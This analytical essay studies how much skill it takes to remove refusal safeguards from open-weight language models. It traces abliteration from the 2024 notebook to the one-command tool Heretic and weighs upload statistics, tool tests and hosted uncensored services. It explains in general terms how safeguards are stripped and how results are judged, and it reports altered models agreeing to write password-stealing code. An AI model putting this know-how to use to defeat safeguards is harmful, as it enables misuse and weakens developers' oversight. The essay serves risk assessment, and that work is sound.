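The forum post settled the first of the job's five parts, choosing a method, for people content to use this one. The notebook and the community scripts supplied most of the code, which was the second part. Direct editing left almost no need for the third, finding data. Hardware was cheap to rent for such a short job. Arditi and colleagues say that altering a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in computing, whereas Lermen and colleagues had spent up to $200 fine-tuning a model of that size in 2023.

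Users still had to adapt the code to their own models. Developers arrange and label the parts of their models differently, so a script written for one model may fail on another. One commenter on the forum post had repeated the result on several models but was having a lot of trouble with a newer family, where the method worked for some requests and not for others. Another had found that a piece of software they needed did not seem to support the new models yet. Both asked for advice, even though they could evidently run and modify research code.

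The early scripts could show that a model had stopped refusing, but the user still had to check whether it had become worse at anything else and decide whether to try again with different choices.

*Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs*, a 2026 forum post, gives a more encouraging account. Its author first repeated the result on one of the models the team had used, and says the notebook made this "fairly straightforward". But the author was hardly a beginner, having gone on to question details of how the method works.

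By June 2024, removing a safeguard in this way seems to have required someone who could adapt a script, like the weekend tinkerer on the skill scale. A less skilled person could probably have run the notebook unchanged, but would have had trouble with any other model. Fine-tuning with a toolkit requires about as much skill as adapting the script. The important difference is that fine-tuning leaves the user to choose training examples, whereas direct editing left mostly technical chores, which one-command tools later automated.

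### Was it right to publish?

The team discussed the risks before publishing, and its post gives several reasons for going ahead. People already knew that a little fine-tuning could undo safety training, and every model in the study had a publicly available "base" version without safety training, so the team did not see publication as "introducing new risk". It also thought that people deciding whether to release more powerful models should know how fragile the safeguards were, and hoped that other researchers would build better ones.

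Later research has weakened the point about base models. Joad and colleagues cite work showing that base models also refuse a good deal, although the mechanism is much weaker in them. Base models are also less convenient because their developers have not trained them to follow instructions. The paper was more cautious than the post. It acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but maintained that this did not much change the risks of releasing open models.

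Some readers objected at the time that fine-tuning can be troublesome and expensive. People were pleased to have the new method, and they would not have been if they had already had something just as good. On this view, publication gave a way to remove safeguards to people who would not have bothered to fine-tune a model, even though it was well known that they could.

Nanda had argued that anyone who really cared would fine-tune a model anyway, and that it takes only one such person to supply everybody else. He later admitted he had been wrong about the demand for the method, which people wanted because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. But he still thinks altered models would have been available either way, and that the paper's effect on research matters more than its effect on misuse. He had also hoped the paper would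 make people more aware of how fragile safeguards are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether anyone acted differently as a result.

These positions are partly compatible. The 2023 fine-tuning experiments show that the safeguards could already be removed, so the team was right that it had created no new possibility. But the experiments don't show that many people could remove them. A safeguard that stops people who lack skill or patience gets weaker each time removal becomes easier, even if an expert could always have got past it. How much that matters depends on whether those people would otherwise have downloaded a model someone else had altered.

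Arditi and colleagues could also have published less. They released a notebook of working code, whereas Lermen and colleagues had held back the details of their method. Leaving out the notebook would probably have delayed others only a little, because the post explains the method fully enough for a competent engineer to rebuild it. To delay them much longer, the team would have had to leave out the explanation too, and then other researchers could not have checked the result.

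Researchers have kept publishing in much the same way. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help attackers but argue that the benefits are greater, partly because their methods require access to a model's internals and so are of little use against deployed systems. That argument applies to hosted models, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access.

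## What changed when removal was reduced to one command?

By the summer of 2024, anyone who could adapt another person's script could edit the refusals out of an open-weight model. Heretic, a free program that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in November 2025, requires less skill because it carries out abliteration automatically after the user types a command. In its first month, Heretic accounted for more than half of the newly altered models on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). That study is the most detailed record of how production changed, but it counts uploads, which don't show how much their makers knew.

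### The choices Heretic took over

The 2024 scripts supplied the code for abliteration but left several technical choices to the user. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), a blog post for security managers, lists them as which layers of the model to edit (the stages through which it processes text), how strong to make the edit, and how to test the result. Users made these choices largely by trial and error. A tutorial could explain them, but the best choices differed between models, so each new model could require more experiments.

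Heretic makes these choices automatically. It aims for a model that seldom refuses but otherwise behaves much as it did before, so it also does some of the checking. But its documentation warns that the program's scores are no substitute for a person's judgement of the finished model.

Weidmann automated abliteration, an already popular method that hobbyists had been using for over a year. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

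### How 10a Labs counted altered models

10a Labs, an AI security company, looked at models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its researchers searched the site for 55 terms associated with altered models, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold the files for a model or dataset, and used the AI model GPT-5 to sort them into five categories.

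| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Blends of altered models with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Only the first row measures production, because somebody removed a safeguard to make each of those 3,471 models. Redistributors made the copies, and they don't need to know how to remove safeguards.

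At least 1,055 producers made the originals. Most of them (61%) published a single model, while the 22 most active made 31% of the total, an average of about 49 models each. Because a few producers made so many of the models, the number of producers is a better guide than the number of models to how many people could remove safeguards.

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The study also relied on producers' descriptions of their models to identify the methods used. For 21% of the originals, it found no indication of the method, and for another 17%, it identified abliteration but not the software used.

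### Before and after November 2025

10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, or 55.5% of that month's output. In early 2026 the share was 54%. The table compares the 22 months before Heretic's release with the four and a half months after. The first row comes directly from the study, and the other two are calculated from its figures.

| Monthly average | Before | After | Increase |
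|---|---|---|---|
| New altered models | 89 | 338 | 3.8 times |
| Producers publishing for the first time | 29 | 92 | 3.2 times |
| New altered models not attributed to Heretic | 89 | 155 | 1.7 times |

If the 132 Heretic models in November were 55.5% of that month's total, the total was about 238, and other methods accounted for the remaining 106. That is slightly above the earlier average of 89, so Heretic seems at first sight to have added to existing production without replacing much of it. The timing also suggests that the tool caused the increase, because a gradual growth of interest in open models would not normally produce more than a hundred extra altered models in a single month.

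But the average of 89 may be a misleading baseline, because it covers a period that began before Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction, when production was presumably low. If production had climbed steadily from zero in January 2024 to 178 models a month in October 2025, the average would still have been 89, but the later rate of 338 would be less than twice the October figure. In that case, some of Heretic's first users would also have switched from older methods, since those methods produced only 106 models in November.

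Production was probably already growing before Heretic came out. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), posted two months earlier, examined 8,608 repositories of altered models and described a growing population. So 3.8 times probably overstates the jump that followed the release, though it is hard to say by how much without monthly figures for 2025.

Heretic accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in output, if the labels are right. The last row of the table shows that output rose by 249 models a month, of which about 183 carried signs of Heretic and 66 did not. Heretic's share could be higher, because some of the models with no stated method may have been made with it, or lower, because some people who used it would otherwise have used a script.

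Weidmann gave the Financial Times a much larger count, saying that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, late May 2026). The 10a Labs figures imply about 830 by early March and, at the same pace, only about 1,300 by late May. Production may have accelerated in the spring, or Weidmann may have included copies. The 10a Labs study may also have missed many Heretic models, in which case it understates the tool's effect.

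### New people, or the same people making more?

The number of producers rose from roughly 640 before the release to at least 1,055 by early March. New producers were arriving about three times as fast as before, and output rose only a little faster than that. The newcomers may account for most of the increase in output, though the similar growth doesn't prove it.

The study's figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the altered models came from new producers and how many from established ones. About 1,510 of the models date from after the release. Each of the 415 or so newcomers published at least one of these, so newcomers made at least 27% of them. If they averaged three each, they made about 82%.

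10a Labs credits Heretic with the growth in producers, but its own figures suggest that Heretic explains only part of it. If Heretic accounted for 55% of the 1,510 later models, it was used to make about 830. Its users made an average of 4.6 models each, according to the study, which implies only about 180 users. Even if all of them were new, more than half of the 415 newcomers must have used something else.

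Missing labels could change this estimate. If 38% of the later models lacked a named tool, as in the whole collection, and Heretic had made all of those too, the same calculation would give about 300 users, still short of 415. The true number of Heretic users would be higher if the average of 4.6 includes models they made by other methods. But on the published figures, a large group of people started removing safeguards in those months without the new tool. Some may have had help from AI coding assistants, which were improving quickly, though the study did not investigate this.

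Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. Only 48.7% stopped after their first, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. The gap would probably have been wider if both groups had had the same amount of time, since Heretic's users had less than five months to publish a second model and some of the fine-tuners had more than two years.

Of the 180 or so users, about 90 published once, and the other 90 made roughly eight models each. One producer used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. Even among skilled people, hardly anyone could have done that by hand if each family had needed its own trial and error.

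This saving of labour is different from lowering the skill needed. An experienced producer who used to spend an evening on each model can now make several, so total output rises even if nobody new joins in. Some of the increase must come from this saving. The high rate of repeat use may also mean that Heretic frustrated fewer beginners, so more of them tried again, or that it attracted enthusiasts who would have persisted with any method.

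Heretic's first users were probably hobbyists who followed online discussions of open models, where users were trading reports on each new version. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post for the AI security company Alice, tracks how many people had starred, or publicly bookmarked, Heretic on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The number stayed low until February 2026 and then climbed past 15,000 by April. Yet Heretic was already responsible for over half of new altered models in November 2025, when few people had heard of it.

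10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March, soon after the tool's star count began to climb. If the publicity attracted many beginners, the study would have included only the first of them. Its figures therefore mostly reflect what a one-command tool did for people already familiar with the hobby.

### What else was growing

Open models were becoming more popular, which could have increased the supply of altered ones even if the skill required had stayed the same. There were more base models to alter and more people who might want the results. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that their cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its numbers of users and models had each nearly doubled, and that people had built more than 113,000 models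 on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

Total uploads did not surge in the same way, though. Hugging Face's second million models took 335 days to arrive, or about 90,000 a month, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). In the first seven months of 2026, the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, or about 75,000 a month, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). These periods don't exactly match those in the 10a Labs study, but uploads of altered models evidently grew much faster than uploads in general.

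The choice of base models had also widened well before Heretic. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new altered models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has been a little lower since. The wider choice may help explain why production grew during 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't explain a sudden increase in November.

The way the study found its models is a more serious problem. People who use Heretic presumably often mention it in a model's name or description, which makes the model easy to find with a keyword search and easy for GPT-5 to label. Models altered with a home-made script and described vaguely are easier to miss. The study also counted only models that were still online, and older models had had more time to be deleted. Both effects would make the increase look larger than it was.

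Upload counts can also miss the most important effects of lowering the skill needed. Someone who removes a safeguard for private use has no reason to publish the result, and a beginner with something to hide may have even less. The study leaves out private repositories and other hosting sites. Many more unskilled people could therefore have started altering models without raising the count. The count could also have risen because a few skilled people had more free time.

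Researchers could get better evidence by asking new producers what they knew beforehand, or by checking whether their accounts had previously published code or other kinds of models. They would learn more about skill from even fifty producers than from another ten thousand repositories. No such evidence has appeared so far.

### Was it expert work before?

10a Labs says that before November 2025, removing a safeguard "required working knowledge of transformer internals", meaning the inner workings of the design these language models are based on. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the work used to require a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it.

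Neither account fits easily with the scripts of 2024. By that summer, hobbyists already had a working notebook and a public tutorial. Anyone following the tutorial had to load a model and run some code, but didn't need to understand why the code worked. By 10a Labs' own count, about 640 producers had published altered models before Heretic existed, and presumably few of them were senior staff at leading labs.

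The claim fits fine-tuning even less well, because someone who trains a model to stop refusing doesn't need to find a refusal direction. 10a Labs still includes fine-tuning in its description of the older workflow.

Knowledge of model internals helped when a script failed on a newer model. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal used to take "a more informed and persistent actor". Persistence mattered because many people who could eventually have got a script to work presumably gave up or never started.

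Descriptions of the present situation can be just as imprecise. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper proposing a defence against abliteration, states that Heretic "requires no ML [machine learning] expertise". That is probably true of running the program, but the paper assumes this about attackers and did not test it on any. The claim about the $400 laptop is also doubtful as a general rule. The blog post for security managers mentions "a capable workstation", and the hardware needed depends on the size of the model.

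### Heretic's place on the skill scale

How the program works is better evidence of its place on the scale than how many people have used it. Heretic's user doesn't have to choose between techniques, write code or collect training examples, and the program automates decisions that used to take repeated experiments. The user still has to find a computer that can handle the model. Heretic checks for compliance and general changes in behaviour, but it can't check whether an answer on a specialised subject is correct.

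Someone who can use a command line, such as an IT-support technician, can therefore abliterate a model, at least if the program supports it. Journalists at the Financial Times did it in under ten minutes. An office worker who has never opened a terminal would probably still get stuck, because installing and starting the program requires typing commands.

The skill needed fell by one level, from adapting a script in 2024 to following typed instructions, a much smaller drop than Schwartz's comparison suggests. It may still have enabled many more people to remove safeguards, because there are far more technicians who can follow typed instructions than web developers who tinker with language models.

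The technician also depends on others in a way the script adapter did not. When the program fails on a new kind of model, the technician can only wait for an update. The wait may be short. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from one new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. But keeping Heretic working takes somebody with his knowledge, and if he and its other contributors stopped, anyone who couldn't change the code would again be unable to remove the safeguards from newer models.

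## Do the tools work without an expert?

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a one-command tool to remove the safeguard from a Llama 3.3 model, which Meta had released for download. They did it in less than ten minutes and "without any specialist hardware", according to The Irish Times, which reprinted their article. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused to discuss.

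Journalists presumably aren't experts in training language models, so this is some evidence that the tools work for non-experts. But the article does not state who ran the program, how much that person already knew, or whether anyone at Alice, which worked with the newspaper on the tests, gave advice. It is also unclear whether the ten minutes included installing the program and downloading the model.

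### The laptop

Some retellings added that the test was run on a standard laptop, but the article mentions no laptop. The law firm Akerman wrote in an alert that the tool had worked "using only a standard laptop". AI Fire's newsletter item *ai safety guardrails stripped from meta google models* also places the test on a standard laptop. The $400 laptop in the Michigan Public interview was part of a claim about the tools in general.

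The equipment matters because Llama 3.3 is a big model. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogged about it when it came out, gave its size as 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Willison found a compressed copy of 43 gigabytes, which would take about an hour to download over a 100-megabit home connection. Willison hoped to run a copy on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, several times what a standard laptop has, but running a model differs from altering it.

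The journalists probably had the model ready before they started timing, or used a machine with a very fast connection. They may have rented graphics cards online, which many people would not count as specialist hardware. They may also have used a smaller version of the model, since the article doesn't give its size. Any of these would fit the newspaper's account without showing that an ordinary laptop could remove the full model's safeguards.

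The article also describes a few of the questions the journalists asked, but it doesn't say how many they asked, how often the altered model still refused, or whether anyone tested its other abilities. It reports that the model responded to a question about the toxicity of a poison, but not whether the answer was right.

### What larger tests found

Alice had published its own test the month before. Orr reports that the company altered six models and gave each one 110 harmful requests, in categories such as malware and violent extremism. The altered models answered 96% to 100% of them, though Orr does not explain how Alice decided what counted as an answer. Orr adds that consumer hardware is enough. Alice sells AI safety services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

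Independent tests show more mixed results. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports tests of four tools on 16 models. Each tool ran on between 5 and all 16 of the models, taking from about two minutes to nearly two hours on data-centre graphics cards. In the worst case, a tool lowered a model's score on school mathematics problems by 18.8 percentage points.

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, is not a beginner, but the study used each tool's recommended settings, as a beginner probably would. Its results are therefore a fair guide to the models beginners would get, provided they had suitable hardware and could get the program to start. The lower coverage figures slightly understate what the tools can do, because Young did not try every combination.

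The loss of mathematical ability was much harder to notice than a program that will not run. The model's mathematics score fell from about 71% to 52%, but its scores for general knowledge and common sense each fell by less than two points. Somebody who chatted with it for a few minutes would probably have noticed nothing wrong. The damage was avoidable, since another tool left the same model's mathematics score slightly higher than before. To find that out, a user would have to test the model's mathematics before and after the alteration, suspect the tool, and try a different one.

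Developers keep changing how they train models to refuse, so a tool that works well on last year's models might fail on this year's. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer ones were not always harder to alter. The result depended on the pair and the method.

For an expert this is a reason to try several methods. A beginner who relies on the default has no particular reason to blame the method for a disappointing result, and may conclude that the model can't be altered. One of the 42 main alterations in the 2026 study failed. The program finished and selected its best attempt, but the resulting model refused about as often as before.

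The results also depend partly on chance. When Young repeated ten of the alterations with a different random starting point, the share of harmful requests that the models still refused typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and by 25 in the most extreme case. Someone who runs a tool once can't tell whether the result is typical.

Experienced people still seem to do better. Young also tested eight altered models that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than the best version Young had made from the same original. The general abilities of those four had barely changed. The comparison doesn't show whether their makers had more skill or used more computing time on more attempts, but it suggests that a single standard run falls some way short of what is possible.

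### Why a beginner may misjudge success

Many tools and studies measure success by counting refusal phrases in a model's replies. A program can quickly check thousands of replies this way, but it can count a failure as a success or a success as a failure, as these invented examples show.

| The model's reply | What a phrase count records | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the request is illegal, then answers it in full | Refusal | The model complied |
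| Cheerfully answers a safer question instead | Compliance | The model avoided the request |
| Offers a few vague sentences | Compliance | The model gave almost no help |
| Repeats one word for a page | Compliance | The alteration damaged the model |
| Gives a fluent answer with a serious mistake in it | Compliance | The model complied but was not competent |

The case in the first row is common. In Young's 2025 study, altered models answered 72.2% of harmful requests according to a phrase count across 900 replies, but 95.7% according to a classifier trained to recognise refusals. Most of the difference came from replies that included warning language but still answered. Such replies may also partly explain why Young's results were patchier than Alice's near-perfect ones, because phrase counts had found that some altered models still refused about half of harmful requests.

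In Young's 2026 results, phrase counts were too high for some models and too low for others, so someone who had altered a single model would not know which way to correct the count. Across the 42 altered models, a count based on the opening of each reply agreed with an independent AI judge to within half a point on average, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual models, the two differed by about 7 points.

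Counting phrases in the full text of the replies did not solve the problem. Young's count gave a refusal rate about 8 points higher than the judge's, largely because models often add warnings towards the end of a long answer.

A model can also stop refusing without becoming helpful. Young used a second automatic judge to check for harmful content instead of refusals. Of the replies that the first judge had not labelled as refusals, the second classed only about three-quarters as harmful. The rest presumably included evasive, vague or harmless answers. Young's test cut long replies short, so some may have ended before any harmful content appeared.

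These AI judges make mistakes as well. Young did not check the main judge against human readers on altered models, so the 7-point figure shows how far two imperfect methods disagree but not which was right. The published version of Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared five AI judges with the author's own reading of 300 replies. On the simple question of whether the model had complied, the worst judge agreed with the author 68% of the time and the best 99.7%, so a beginner who picks a judge without checking it could end up with either.

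Most beginners would probably skip all this and ask the model a few questions. If an altered model still refuses one harmful request in five, someone who tries three requests has about an even chance of seeing no refusals (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). The chance of being misled is higher if all three requests are on the same subject, because alteration doesn't affect every subject equally. Sokhansanj found a much smaller change for requests involving prejudice than for most others.

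Programs that report how much an alteration has disturbed a model may falsely reassure users. The usual measure compares how the original and altered models begin their replies to harmless requests. In Young's 2026 study, this measure was unrelated to how much ability the models had lost. Most lost little, with average scores across five tests changing by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But in an additional experiment with a modified method, a programming test revealed that one model had lost 53 points, even though the measure stayed within the limit Young had set.

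### How well do altered models in circulation comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models published on Hugging Face. The first version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, from September 2025, reported that the altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unaltered models. The journal version, published a month later, reported 80.0% and 19.2%.

The journal version used a different AI judge, which probably accounts for part of the six-point rise. Sokhansanj later compared five AI judges, including the earlier one, with human reading, and the earlier judge agreed with the human reading on compliance 89% of the time. The choice of judge hardly affects the main finding, because a gap of 55 or 60 points between altered and unaltered models is far too large to be a scoring error. It matters more for finer comparisons, such as between two altered models.

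Both versions count a vague reply as compliant if the model goes along with the request, so they overstate how much the models help. The figures also show that a model advertised as "uncensored" may still refuse many requests. Sokhansanj collected these models two months before the first release of Heretic, so the figures describe what people made with older scripts, training and other techniques. The makers of some of the most compliant models combined more than one technique, which takes more knowledge than running a single program.

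Sokhansanj chose one model from each of 20 families, favouring large and recent ones that would still run on a single rented machine. Because this selection was not random either, the average could be different for the thousands of untested models.

Model size had no clear effect on compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. A beginner restricted to small models can therefore get one that answers almost anything, but its answers will tend to be worse because larger models generally know more and reason better.

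### Very large models

Nearly all the evidence about these tools comes from models of modest size. The largest model in Young's 2025 comparison had about 15 billion weights, and the largest in the 2026 comparison had about 32 billion. In Sokhansanj's full collection of repositories, the most common size by far was about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The most capable open-weight models can have hundreds of billions of weights.

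A model with 700 billion weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes if each weight were stored in 16 bits. The graphics cards Young used in 2025 hold 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. Zhang gives a price for the H100, which has the same amount of memory, and at that price 18 cards would cost about $720,000. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the number of cards to five, but could lower the model's quality.

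People can rent the cards by the hour, so money is a smaller obstacle than the purchase price suggests. Engineering may be a bigger one, because somebody has to divide the model among many cards, probably in several computers, and keep them working together. If the job fails halfway, the cause could be the network, the memory, the model's unusual design or the tool itself. Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides part of the neural network into sections and uses only a few of them for each word. Young's 2025 study included no models of this type, so its compatibility figures may not apply to them.

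The clearest recent example of an altered large model comes from a company. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards at the end of August, the same month that the Chinese company Z.ai released the original. A business with engineers and money can therefore alter even a large model soon after its release. This example doesn't show that hobbyists are unable to do the same, and a skilled one with rented GPUs quite possibly could. But there is no comparable test of a beginner altering a model of that size, and the Financial Times result is a poor substitute because it involved a model of at most 70 billion weights.

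This limit depends on software as well as hardware. A tool that automatically split a very large model across rented GPUs would handle much of the engineering, just as fine-tuning toolkits took over the training code. The user would still have to test whether the altered model was any good, and each round of tests would cost more than for a small model.

### Skills replaced and skills hidden

On models of moderate size, people using the tools don't need to know how to write the code or choose the edit. The IT-support technician on the skill scale can turn a model that refuses into one that mostly doesn't.

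The tools have not replaced the engineering skill needed to work with very large models. A technician who lacks that skill can tell when something has gone wrong, because the program runs out of memory or stops with an error. An AI coding assistant may be able to fix the problem.

The tools hide the skills that a user needs when a program finishes normally but the result is poor. An engineer would ask whether the default method suited the model, repeat the run, test the model on questions that the program had not used, and compare its mathematics and programming with the original's. The technician sees a finished file and a low refusal count. A coding assistant could probably run the same tests, but the technician is unlikely to ask for them without noticing a problem.

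How much a user's lack of expertise matters depends on what they want from the model. Anyone can tell whether a poem is insulting, but checking technical answers still takes a specialist. Whether such answers make an unskilled person more dangerous is a separate question. Properly testing the model's general abilities probably requires at least someone who can adapt existing scripts.

This is an inference from how the tools performed for researchers. A direct test would give one of the tools to a few dozen technicians, ask each how well the alteration had worked, and compare their answers with an expert's. Nobody appears to have published such a test. For a beginner who doubts the result, downloading an altered model from a more experienced producer is easier than learning to test it.

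## Who needs the tools when altered models can be downloaded or rented?

Someone who downloads an altered model doesn't have to do any of the five parts of removing a safeguard, because another person has already done them and anyone can copy the resulting file. The skill needed to make an altered model is therefore a poor guide to the skill needed to use one.

A few producers can supply many users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the most productive 5% of producers had made 60% of the altered models it covered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-play website running on an uncensored model that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. That is about 13 times the number of producers 10a Labs found on all of Hugging Face.

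Many users surely lack the skill to remove a safeguard, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, but they don't need that skill if they can download or rent a model that someone else has already altered.

### How one file reaches many computers

A producer's file is often too big for a home computer. Redistributors compress it, typically to about a quarter of its size, and save the result in formats that popular programs can open.

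10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original altered model, but the copies were unevenly spread. Redistributors made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Other producers' models averaged just under two copies each, and many presumably had none.

Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies. The busiest, which describes itself as a team, made 2,905 of them with a partly automated process. It also takes public requests for smaller versions of particular models, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Another account had converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and altered models were incidental to its work. Altered models thus spread partly as a by-product of a service that open-model hobbyists use for ordinary reasons.

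Only 24% of producers, or about 250 people and teams, also redistributed models. Since there were at least 1,011 redistributors, roughly three-quarters of them had never published an altered model of their own. The study recorded only what accounts published, so some of these redistributors may know how to make one but choose not to. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and redistributors simply take what producers have made public.

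Downloading also spares the user some of the checking. A one-command tool produces a model that nobody else has tried, whereas a downloader can pick one that thousands of people have used and read their complaints. This feedback is only a partial check, because users notice refusals and gibberish much sooner than a subtle technical mistake, but it is probably better than the two or three questions a beginner would think to ask.

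Downloaders are limited to models that somebody else has chosen to alter. This is rarely a problem for popular models, but the selection leans towards small ones. Of the models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the best open-weight models have.

### Applications multiplied before removal became easy

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on altered models and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic came out in November.

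10a Labs links the timing to Ollama, a free program that lets people run a model on their own computer after typing a single command. Documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, while 14% mentions downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of altered models, made by a single creator, powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to how easily people can install the family through Ollama, and secondarily to the number of models its creator has published.

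This suggests that, at least until the end of 2025, easy installation did more to put altered models into use than easy removal of safeguards did. Nearly 2,000 altered models already existed when Heretic appeared. A developer who wanted a chatbot that never refused needed only one that was simple to install, so another thousand would have made little difference.

However, this evidence rests only on timing, and AI coding assistants were also making all kinds of software quicker to write in 2025. Applications built on altered models might therefore have multiplied even if models had remained as awkward to install as before. A comparison with the growth of applications built on unaltered open models would help, but 10a Labs did not make one. The study also relied on its unchecked AI classifier to sort the applications.

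Easier removal also keeps the supply of altered models up to date, which a count of applications doesn't measure. Automatic tools shorten the wait for an altered version of each new release. Without newer altered versions, someone restricted to those of mid-2025 would by now be using models well behind the best open-weight ones. It seems likely that easy installation determined how many people could use altered models, while easy removal affected how recent those models were.

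Someone has to do some programming to build an application, but its users may not need to program at all. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 110 refer to Telegram, a messaging app where users can talk to an altered model much as they would to any other contact, possibly without knowing which model is replying.

People who build malicious applications don't need to alter a model either. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. In one of its case studies, a developer had published two hacking tools built on the same altered model, adding instructions and an interface without changing the model further.

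### What newcomers learn on underground forums

To learn how criminals use uncensored models, Lin and colleagues first had to find the models. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Testing them one by one would have taken more than 13 years, at ten minutes to install each. The researchers could not rely on the models' descriptions because many were incomplete.

The researchers used the models' origins instead, because descriptions often mention which earlier model a new one came from, or which examples it was trained on, even when they omit whether it refuses anything. They built a network linking 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets. They labelled 1,218 of the models as uncensored, sorted 171 datasets into censored and uncensored, and trained a program to infer the rest from the connections. For instance, if somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored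 model on harmful examples, the program could infer that the result was uncensored too.

This produced a list of 11,598 models. The researchers tested 84 of them, chosen at random, and all 84 were uncensored, so probably less than 4% of the full list is wrong. The check can't show how many uncensored models the program missed.

Lin and colleagues call any model without proper protections "uncensored", so their total is not a count of removed safeguards. Their list includes compressed copies, as well as base models that never had a safeguard. The most popular model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads, is one of these base models. The list is therefore weak evidence of how many people can remove a safeguard, but it gives a good idea of how much choice people have if they can't.

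The study's evidence on skill comes from 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Most were about erotic role-play, malicious code or hacking. Experienced users gave new ones detailed instructions, scripts and tools for building their own versions of the chatbots that criminals sell. A newcomer with this kind of help can rely on someone else's skill without learning much.

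Thirty-two listings is a small number, and although they show that people offered help, they don't show whether the newcomers succeeded. Some newcomers may also have needed the help, since there would have been little demand for detailed instructions if everyone on these forums could easily set up an uncensored chatbot.

Some newcomers do get sent to the removal tools. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI to help with scam calls and asked how to get around a model's guardrails. Another user recommended Heretic. Using an already altered model seems easier, but perhaps the person asking wanted to keep a particular model, or the person answering just knew about the tool. One exchange can't show which kind of advice is more common.

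### Renting an altered model

People who download a model still need a computer that can run it, but users of a hosted service do not. The Palo Alto start-up that launched an altered GLM-5.3 at the end of August lets customers use it through a web browser or through an API, which lets other software connect to it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company runs the model itself and does not offer the altered weights for download.

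The customer can therefore use a large model without the graphics cards or engineering it requires. The original GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker. A small model that runs on a home laptop is a poor substitute.

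In October the start-up added a cheaper model that accepts images as well as text. Wright (2026), reporting the launch in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, describes an earlier test by the technology news site TechCrunch, in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. The test doesn't show whether the code or the advice would have worked.

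Renting can be very cheap. 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to 144 models, including most of the big commercial names and some uncensored models. It charges 20 cents to send one of its uncensored models a million word fragments, which is more text than *War and Peace* contains. The company commissioned another uncensored model from the creator of the model family used in 30% of the GitHub applications. It also sells one altered with Heretic, so paying customers can use the result of a single run of this one-command tool without having heard of it.

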